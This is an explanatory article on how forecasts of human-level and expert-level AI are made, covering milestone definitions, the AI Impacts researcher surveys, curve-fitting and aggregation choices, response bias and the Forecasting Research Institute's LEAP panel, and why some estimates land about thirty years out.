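# When AI might reach human-level and expert-level ability: how the forecasts are made and why some point to about thirty years

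## What is being forecast, and what a date means

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach given levels of ability. Forecasters call the resulting dates "AI timelines". Laypeople usually ask when a machine will be as able as a good doctor, lawyer or engineer, or when one will match physicists such as Albert Einstein or J. Robert Oppenheimer. Researchers, professional forecasters and company heads have published many answers. Most give a median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone. Published medians now range from the late 2020s to about 2050 and beyond.

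Forecasts differ partly because people disagree about how fast the technology will improve, but much of the spread comes from people dating different events or interpreting a date differently. It also matters when a forecast was made. The forecast horizon is the number of years from then until the predicted date, so a median of 2050 was thirty years away in 2020 and is twenty-four years away in 2026.

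### The milestones

Two of the most exact definitions come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. They defined full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The respondents' median years for the two milestones are about seventy years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and the definitions therefore seem to describe nearly the same event.

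HLMI has also had an easier meaning. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the name for machines able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. That is a much lower bar, since machines need only match a typical human in most professions, not outperform humans at all tasks, and there is no condition on cost. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give both definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, but at one point attribute the older wording to the newer survey. They say that language models did the primary drafting, under human direction and checking. The review is a good overview of the field, but the original surveys are safer sources for exact wording.

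Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common term and the loosest. Roughly, it means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a far stricter test. The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A system could pass Alexander's test years before it passed the Institute's, so a later date from the Institute's panel need not mean that the panel expects slower progress.

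The layperson's two questions need two more terms. Expert-level AI matches good professionals in their own fields. Einstein-level AI matches the very best scientists, including in original theory and the direction of large projects. Few forecasters have dated exactly this second milestone, but several have dated something close to it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "top-expert-dominating AI" in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also describes a milestone for a single profession, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Hiroaki Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge of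 2016, which Sarma and colleagues count among the definitions in use, aims for an AI capable of discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

For intellectual work, the order of difficulty is fairly clear. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI and Alexander's AGI are at the lower end, followed by the Institute's AGI, then AI that dominates top experts, and finally Einstein-level AI. HLMI and FAOL in the newer wording don't fit this scale well because they also cover physical work and require machines to do the work more cheaply than people. Read literally, they are the hardest of all, because "every task" includes both theoretical physics and house wiring, so machines would have to outperform both Einstein and an electrician. The seventy-year gap between their forecasts strongly suggests that respondents did not read both definitions literally.

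Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who did much to popularize the term, first used it to mean AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some later forecasters have made this measurable by defining it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An AGI that nobody was allowed to use would not qualify, but a system that falls short of AGI could if it sped up research enough.

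### Capability, use and social change

A single technology can have several dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an AI system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it, from when businesses and the public have built it into their products and routines. Measurable changes in productivity, employment or national security come later still. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

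The length of these gaps is disputed. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives it a 50% chance of lasting less than ten years, partly because the personal computer took about twenty to spread through the jobs where it was useful. He argues that the gap could be shorter because a capable enough AI could handle much of its own installation and staff training, or longer mainly because of regulation.

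Even dates for capability can mean different things. When Grace and colleagues asked about individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task in less than a year if it chose to, so a task can count as feasible before any machine does it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be commercially available. A working system that its developer has not released could therefore meet the first standard but not the second.

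### A date as a spread of probability

A serious forecast is based on a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the milestone will have been reached by each future year. The curve starts near zero and can only rise. The 10% point is the year by which the forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance that the milestone will have been reached. The 50% point is the median year, and the forecaster would be surprised if the milestone had not been reached by the 90% point.

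The HLMI curve from the researcher survey shows how lopsided these spreads can be. It reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Adamczewski (2024) reads two more points off the curve in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. The rise from 20% to 50% takes sixteen years, and the rise from 50% to 80% takes sixty-three. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs, then averaged the probabilities across respondents for each year to get the HLMI curve.

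Some probability curves never reach 90%. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky now described transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring a "qualitatively different future". He put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers the possibility that it arrives after 2100 or never.

The median year is therefore different from "the expected date". In ordinary speech, an expected date is the one a person plans around. In statistics, it is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. For a curve with a long tail of late dates, that average falls well after the median, and if the forecaster allows any chance of "never", the average is not finite. Averaging a group's answers can also mislead. When survey respondents named the number of years until HLMI would be 90% likely, Adamczewski found a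 median answer of 50 years and a mean of about 457,000, because a few people had typed enormous numbers. He advises against reporting the median year alone and prefers to give two points on the curve.

A forecaster whose median date is thirty years away can still think there is a substantial chance of reaching the milestone within ten years. Suppose that the chance of arrival is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance that the milestone has not been reached after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A median of thirty years means that (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is about 2.3%. The chance of arrival within ten years is therefore 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. The cumulative chance reaches 10% in the fifth year and 90% after about a century, and the average wait is about 44 years.

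If the chance is the same every year and the median is thirty years away, it will still be thirty years away after ten years in which nothing happens. A forecaster who repeats "about thirty years" a decade later may therefore be consistent. Until the event happens, the forecaster's track record is hard to judge. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes fifty years on average to occur. Until it does, people who forecast almost 0% will score better than people who correctly forecast 2%.

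The yearly chance may change over time, and the median alone does not show how. All three forecasts below have a median about thirty years away.

| Yearly chance, first ten years | Yearly chance after that | Arrival within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 50% | 75% |
| 4% | 1.4% | 34% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 5% | 50% | 81% |

The middle row is similar in shape, though not in date, to the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that expects AI much sooner. The article argues that AI improves fastest while computing power and the research workforce are growing fastest, and that both will run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. The yearly chance of a breakthrough would then be high now and drop substantially if that window closes without one. The article's very rough estimates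 are 40% for transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a somewhat later arrival before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including a world that looks fairly normal for decades. The article adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, which suggests that the second digit of any such number deserves little weight.

### Conditions on a forecast

Many published dates are conditional forecasts, but people often omit the condition when they repeat the date. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues estimated when HLMI would arrive, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their forecasts therefore exclude the possibility of a great war or a collapse of research funding, and anyone who thinks such events are likely should expect a later date than the survey's. The FAOL question did not tell respondents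 to make this assumption.

A reader can turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one by weighting each case by its probability. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and only 10% if somebody does. If a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. The adjustment matters most for the shortest forecasts. Lifland and colleagues think their Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the odds from 80,000 Hours apply "absent a major pause". Some forecasters go further and assume that progress is as fast as feasible, so their date is close to the earliest possible one.

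A forecast date can also be conditional on AGI arriving by some deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AGI was before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, what year it would arrive. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Together they imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s.

Forecasts also depend on other conditions that are unstated or appear only in an introduction. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and that AI research has stalled before, in periods called "winters".

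### The kinds of evidence

Forecasters work from indirect evidence. They survey AI researchers and pool the judgments of expert panels, public forecasting platforms and financial markets. They calculate base rates from how long people have tried to build such machines without success. Some estimate how much computation a brain-like system would need and when that amount will become affordable, while others measure how quickly AI systems are improving and extrapolate. Games such as chess and Go, in which machines went from competent to unbeatable, offer some evidence of how long AI might take to go from expert level to Einstein level. Forecasters who expect progress to take decades point to bottlenecks such as tasks with no clear right answer, scarce chips and slow physical experiments. The dates in some earlier forecasts have already passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

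## Surveys of AI researchers

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a machine would reach adult human intelligence. He reported in *Nature* the next year that almost all of them expected it to take at least twenty years, with opinion divided between twenty years, fifty years and longer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Müller and Bostrom, reports a poll of specialists from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. This put the 50% date roughly thirty years away, under Müller and Bostrom's own easier definition of HLMI.

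These polls asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show whether researchers changed their minds. That requires repeatedly asking the same kind of people the same question, which the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has done four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (in 2016, summer 2022, October 2023 and December 2024). AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

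### The four rounds

The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 they wrote to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352, or 21%, replied. In 2022 they took all the previous year's authors at the same conferences and randomly divided them between their survey and one run by another research team. They then contacted the roughly 4,271 people in their share whose addresses they could find. AI Impacts counted 738 replies, some partial, a rate of 17%.

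The 2023 round added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and 2,778 people took part. The 2024 round used the same six venues. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

Each respondent forecast only one of the two main milestones, either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, or full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations. The questions also came in two framings, which AI Impacts calls fixed-probabilities and fixed-years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability that it would have happened by each of three set dates.

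Grace and colleagues note that the fixed-years format tends to produce later forecasts, although a person with a settled view would give answers that fit the same curve in either format. To reduce this effect, the organisers divide respondents between the two formats and combine the results.

| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI median year (years ahead) | FAOL median year (years ahead) |
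|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 (45) | 2138 (122) |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 (37 or 38) | 2164 (142) |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) |

Sources differ on whether the 2022 survey's HLMI forecast was 2059 or 2060. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave the preliminary result as 37 years, or 2059, and Portfolio repeats that date in its account of the latest round. But the abstract of the journal paper on the 2023 round describes 2047 as thirteen years earlier than the previous result, which implies 2060, and Sarma and colleagues use that date. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a wait of about 37.5 years from the middle of 2022 can give either year depending on when one rounds.

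The FAOL figure for 2016 is less well documented. The 2017 paper rounds it to 120 years, which would be 2136. The exact figure, 2138, comes from a prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, which cites an appendix of the 2023 paper. That question's page also gives 2048 where the journal has 2047, so the last digit of 2138 is unreliable.

The organisers left out of the series one other survey, in which Zhang and colleagues questioned conference authors in 2019. They reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable.

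### How the dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only a year or two earlier. Grace described the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the one six years before. That is true of the expected time remaining until HLMI, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

Then, in fourteen months, the HLMI median moved thirteen years earlier and the FAOL median forty-eight years earlier. The release of ChatGPT during those months very likely contributed. The organisers had also expanded the survey from two venues to six, which could account for some of the change. Over the next fourteen months, the medians moved earlier again, by five years for HLMI and eighteen for FAOL. The venues stayed the same, so they can't explain this second shift, though a smaller share of the people contacted replied.

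The FAOL series is much noisier than the HLMI series. Between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL date moved twenty-six years later, while the HLMI date, from the same survey and the same kind of respondent, moved slightly earlier. Nothing that happened in AI during those years explains the FAOL delay. The shape of the cumulative probability curve is a better explanation. Where the curve is nearly flat, it takes decades to rise a few percentage points, so a slight change in the average probability can move the date at which it crosses 50% by decades. Neither the twenty-six-year shift nor the forty-eight-year shift should be read as evidence that respondents changed their minds by that much.

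### Tasks against occupations

In all four rounds, the median forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) is at least fifty years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the latest round, the gap is fifty-six years. This order conflicts with the definitions, since machines that can do every task could do every occupation, and FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

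Each respondent gets only one of the two questions, chosen at random, so no one need have contradicted himself. The random assignment also means the gap can't be due to more sceptical researchers having answered the question about occupations. Nearly all of it must come from a very large framing effect, caused by the wording of the questions and what surrounds them.

The questions differ in more than the word "task" or "occupation". Grace and colleagues point out that respondents answer a series of questions about particular jobs before the FAOL question asks them to date the automation of all occupations. Thinking about particular jobs first may make the last few occupations seem harder to automate. The HLMI question has no such lead-in. It also assumes that science continues undisrupted, which the FAOL question does not. That assumption should make the HLMI date somewhat earlier, but it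 seems unlikely to explain a gap of fifty-six years. According to Portfolio, the organisers say that they don't know why the gap is so large, and that the definitions and the framing may each account for part of it.

The survey shows that many AI researchers have no fixed date in mind and work one out on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. It can't show whether the FAOL or the HLMI answer is more thoughtful. One reason to favor FAOL is that the preceding questions made people consider real jobs, with their physical work and odd exceptions. But the word "occupation" may also make people think of laws, unions and customers who prefer a human, all of which they were told to ignore, and that is a reason to favor HLMI.

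### From three answers to a headline date

The published year, 2047, comes from fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and then averaging the curves, and both steps affect the result.

For the fitting, the analysts use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, in which the density of arrivals after *t* years is

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*).

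Here *θ* stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis, *k* sets its shape, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. When *k* = 1, the event has the same chance every year, and when *k* is above 1, the yearly chance starts low and rises. For each respondent, the analysts choose the *k* and *θ* whose cumulative curve passes closest to the three answers. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it usually misses some of the three answers slightly.

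Suppose a respondent given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% answers 5, 30 and 100 years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* = 43 fits almost perfectly, and its median is the 30 years the respondent named. Suppose another respondent, given fixed years, answers 10% for 10 years from now, 19% for 20 and 34% for 40. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* = 95 fits these answers, and its median is about 66 years. This respondent gave no answer for any date beyond 40 years, so that median is an extrapolation that assumes the curve keeps its gamma shape.

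A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never come. A respondent who holds that view can only name a very distant year.

The second step is to combine the individual curves. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by a given year at 1%, 30% and 80%, the mean is 37% and the median is 30%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen. The three odds here are 1/99, 3/7 and 4. Their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.26, which corresponds to a probability of about 21%.

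The same three opinions yield 37%, 30% or 21%, and none of these is a mistake, because the methods treat extreme answers differently. If the most doubtful researcher had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would barely change and the median would not change at all, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 21% to about 5%. That drop is reasonable if the researcher knows something that makes the event almost impossible, but if he typed a tiny number to express a vague "no", the method gives his answer far too much influence.

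Grace and colleagues use the mean. An example with three imaginary respondents shows how this shapes the final curve. Each respondent expects a chance that stays the same from year to year, and their medians are 10, 30 and 150 years.

| Years until the chance reaches | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early respondent | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Middle respondent | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Late respondent | 48 | 150 | 348 |
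| Mean of the three curves | 7.5 | 30 | 130 |
| Median of the three curves | 10 | 30 | 70 |

In this example, the two methods give the same midpoint but differ elsewhere. The mean curve starts to rise earlier because of the early respondent, and then takes 130 years to reach 80% because of the late one. Part of its long tail comes from disagreement between respondents, but averaging makes the result look like one very uncertain person's forecast.

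The real data show the same pattern. In 2023, the median answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was fifty years, but the averaged HLMI curve reaches only 80% after eighty-seven years. Processing the answers can also shift the midpoint. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the median raw answers for full automation of labor as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50%, and 200 years for 90%. The published date for a 50% chance was about twenty years later than the raw median of 100 years.

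### One date in place of two

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much such choices matter. When he replaced the gamma distribution with a flexible one that passes through all three of a respondent's answers, the combined results changed only slightly. He had a weak preference for aggregating with the median rather than the mean, because the median gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, while the mean gives two different curves.

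His other change, pooling the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, had a far larger effect. The median of that forecast is 2073, fifty years after the survey, compared with 2047 for HLMI alone.

If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) describe nearly the same thing, the organisers in effect asked one question in two ways, and a fair summary should account for the framing effect by using both sets of answers. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey cite the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so the public mostly hears the earlier date, even though the two have about equal claim to represent what researchers think.

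However, nobody was asked the pooled question. The year 2073 falls between two clusters of opinion, and it depends on how many people happened to get each question and how much weight each group receives. A different but equally defensible weighting would move it by years. Pooling also treats the gap between the clusters as noise around a true opinion, when one of the questions may work better than the other. The 2073 figure makes more sense as a measure of how much the headline date depends on wording than as an improved date.

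Newspapers tend to treat a lone median as a prediction for a particular year, which strengthens the case for giving two points on the curve, as Adamczewski does.

The pooling also affects whether these surveys support a forecast of about thirty years. Thirty years from 2026 is 2056, which is fourteen years after the latest HLMI median (2042) and forty-two years before the latest FAOL median (2098). The surveys therefore support a forecast of about thirty years only for a reader who gives weight to both wordings.

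### Who replies

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not answer. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results will be misleading however large the sample is. Suppose that respondents put the chance of HLMI by some year at 50% on average, and that non-respondents would have said 40%. The average for everyone invited would then be 41%. Because the probability curve flattens past its middle, that nine-point difference could easily make the year in which the average reaches 50% a decade later.

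Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are optimistic about the field's potential may be more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, defends the 15% response rate of the 2023 round and lists precautions against this bias. The organisers paid respondents and said little in the invitation about the survey's contents, so that strong feelings about the future of AI would have less influence on who clicked the link. They also compared respondents with non-respondents, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

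This comparison is better practice than in many surveys, and it makes a large bias less likely. But it covers only traits that the organisers could look up for people who never replied, so it can't include those people's opinions on when HLMI will arrive.

A participant in a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, also defended the survey by arguing that even if non-response ruined it for some purposes, comparisons between questions would suffer less. That seems right, and it applies to comparisons between years too, if the same sort of people decline to answer each time. But the response rate has halved since 2016, and those who answered in 2024 may differ from those who answered eight years earlier. The drop from 2047 to 2042 is small enough that such a shift could explain part of it.

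### The missing laboratories

Another gap in the sample probably pushes the dates the other way. The survey finds its respondents through papers published at certain venues, where the companies that build the most advanced systems now publish less. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at these companies are probably under-represented. These researchers are also the most likely to have used a model that outsiders have not yet seen.

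*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at one such company, Anthropic. It found that 91% of them expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. These figures compare the staff with the general public, so they do not show how far the staff differ from conference authors. Still, the staff's median forecast for anything like Einstein-level science is unlikely to fall in the 2040s, unless they took a Nobel-level discovery to be a much narrower feat than doing a Nobel laureate's job.

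Including many more AI company employees might not improve the sample. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to join an AI company, and once they join, they have a stake in its success. They may predict early dates because they have better information, because of this selection effect, or both. A survey of published researchers has the advantage of including many people with less at stake.

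### Contradictions, and skill at forecasting

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round a very large survey "full of contradictions", and the gap between its forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) supports his view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the organisers framed the question on human extinction, but this criticism doesn't apply to the forecast dates.

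The organisers publish both series, and AI Impacts put the conflicting answers, along with the wide disagreement between individuals, first in its list of interesting results. The trend across rounds can be defended separately from the dates themselves. If each wording introduces its own error, keeping the wording the same should largely cancel that error when one round is compared with the next. The forecast dates in both series have moved closer to the present in every round since 2022. This argument does not support the dates themselves, which are half a century apart in the two series and are what most people quote.

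AI researchers may not be the best people to ask when HLMI will arrive. Those who design training methods know which problems are hard this year, but dating HLMI also requires a view on investment, chip supply, robotics and the behavior of governments over several decades. On these, researchers may be no better informed than any other careful reader of the news. Grace and colleagues concede most of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI with no known special skill at forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. They claim only that researchers are well placed to contribute something to a collective guess. A defender of the survey in the forum discussion also conceded that few of the respondents had thought at length about the long-term effects of AI.

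Recent results suggest that technical knowledge does help with short-term forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, but both groups underestimated progress. The experts' advantage may not extend to forecasts over decades, because a researcher can know what the next generation of models will do without knowing when the last human job will become automatable. But if conference authors also tend to underestimate progress, their HLMI dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

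### What respondents in 2024 could not know

The latest forecasts, including the 2042 date, were published in September 2026 but collected in December 2024, so they were twenty-one months old at publication. The respondents had qualified for the survey with papers from 2023.

The surveyed researchers answered before the progress that Todd scored, which outran almost everyone's forecasts. They also answered before the first serious outside attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. For that attempt, four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They reported in November 2026 that development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*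 (2026) describes the finding and the doubts about it. Anthropic blacked out the most important data, saying competitors could use them, so outsiders can't check the estimate. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

If the finding holds, it matters directly for the survey, because respondents who assume people will keep doing the research at their usual pace will give later dates than those who expect machines to take over much of the work. The finding would matter less for the parts of HLMI that depend on robots and factories.

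A newer but weak poll comes from the news outlet Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those who answered, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so the median answer was less than five years away. Over half also thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with such early dates.

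This poll can't substitute for a fifth round of the AI Impacts survey because it had only 103 respondents, asked about a much easier milestone and didn't require machines to be cheaper than human workers. Like the other evidence, it suggests that a fifth round would probably give an earlier date for HLMI. How much earlier is hard to predict from the previous rounds, because the date came forward by thirteen years in one interval of fourteen months and by five in the next.

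## Forecasting panels, public platforms and financial markets

People who fill in a survey once will probably never hear how accurate their answers were, and they lose nothing by being careless. In a forecasting panel, the same people are questioned repeatedly, so a change in the results is more likely to mean that they changed their minds rather than that different people answered. Public platforms such as Metaculus score their users once the answer is known. In a financial market, people who misjudge the future lose money.

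### How forecasts are scored

The most common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of

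*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If the forecaster believes 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting either 10% or 50% gives 0.25. Without the squaring, the same person would do best by reporting 0%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest answers get the best expected score.

For a question about a date, the forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. The score can then be the logarithm of the probability density that the curve gave to the actual date. This rule is also proper, and it gives a very low score to anyone who treated the actual date as almost impossible.

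### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest project of this kind on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028, with new questions each month. At its launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel partly fills the gap that conference surveys leave.

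The experts' professions made little difference to their early forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts still disagreed widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore still leave much of the uncertainty.

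Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive under the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition, which requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals at a limited cost. The Institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance, so it does not rise as professionals get better by using AI. A footnote in the Institute's summary describes the milestone more loosely, as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, which would be even harder.

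The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, they gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives approximate overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
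| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between the panel's 2050 and 2065 values reaches a 50% chance in about 2057, thirty-one years after the survey. This supports a horizon of about thirty years more directly than the conference surveys do, since they give such a date only when two conflicting answers are pooled. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it happens, so their overall chance reaches 40% in that year, three years sooner.

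Multiplying medians is only approximate because the median for each question may come from a different person. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%. If it arrives by then, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 30% and 80% respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 30%, 24% and 76%, with a median of 30%. The discrepancy disappears if the experts who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. That seems probable, so 40% by 2050 is a reasonable estimate.

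The same wave repeated a question from the panel's first wave, on how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panelists answered on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their first answer. Opinion therefore shifted modestly over the nine months, and this is a much cleaner measure of that change than the AI Impacts series, in which each round reaches different people.

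The next wave was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050.

### A question about other people's answers

A question in the panel's first wave described three versions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid version, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each version as the best match. The Institute first reported their answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

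Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the blogger titotal showed why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A person might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect the panel to recognize it 90% of the time when it occurs and to report it wrongly 20% of the time when it doesn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, well above the 23% chance the person gives to rapid progress itself.

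When a question asks for a share of panelists, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same person expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if not. Under squared error, which the Institute used, the best answer is the average of the two cases weighted by their probabilities, again 36%. Under absolute error it is 20%, the share in the likelier case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted that he had given his own probability of rapid progress instead, and others probably did too.

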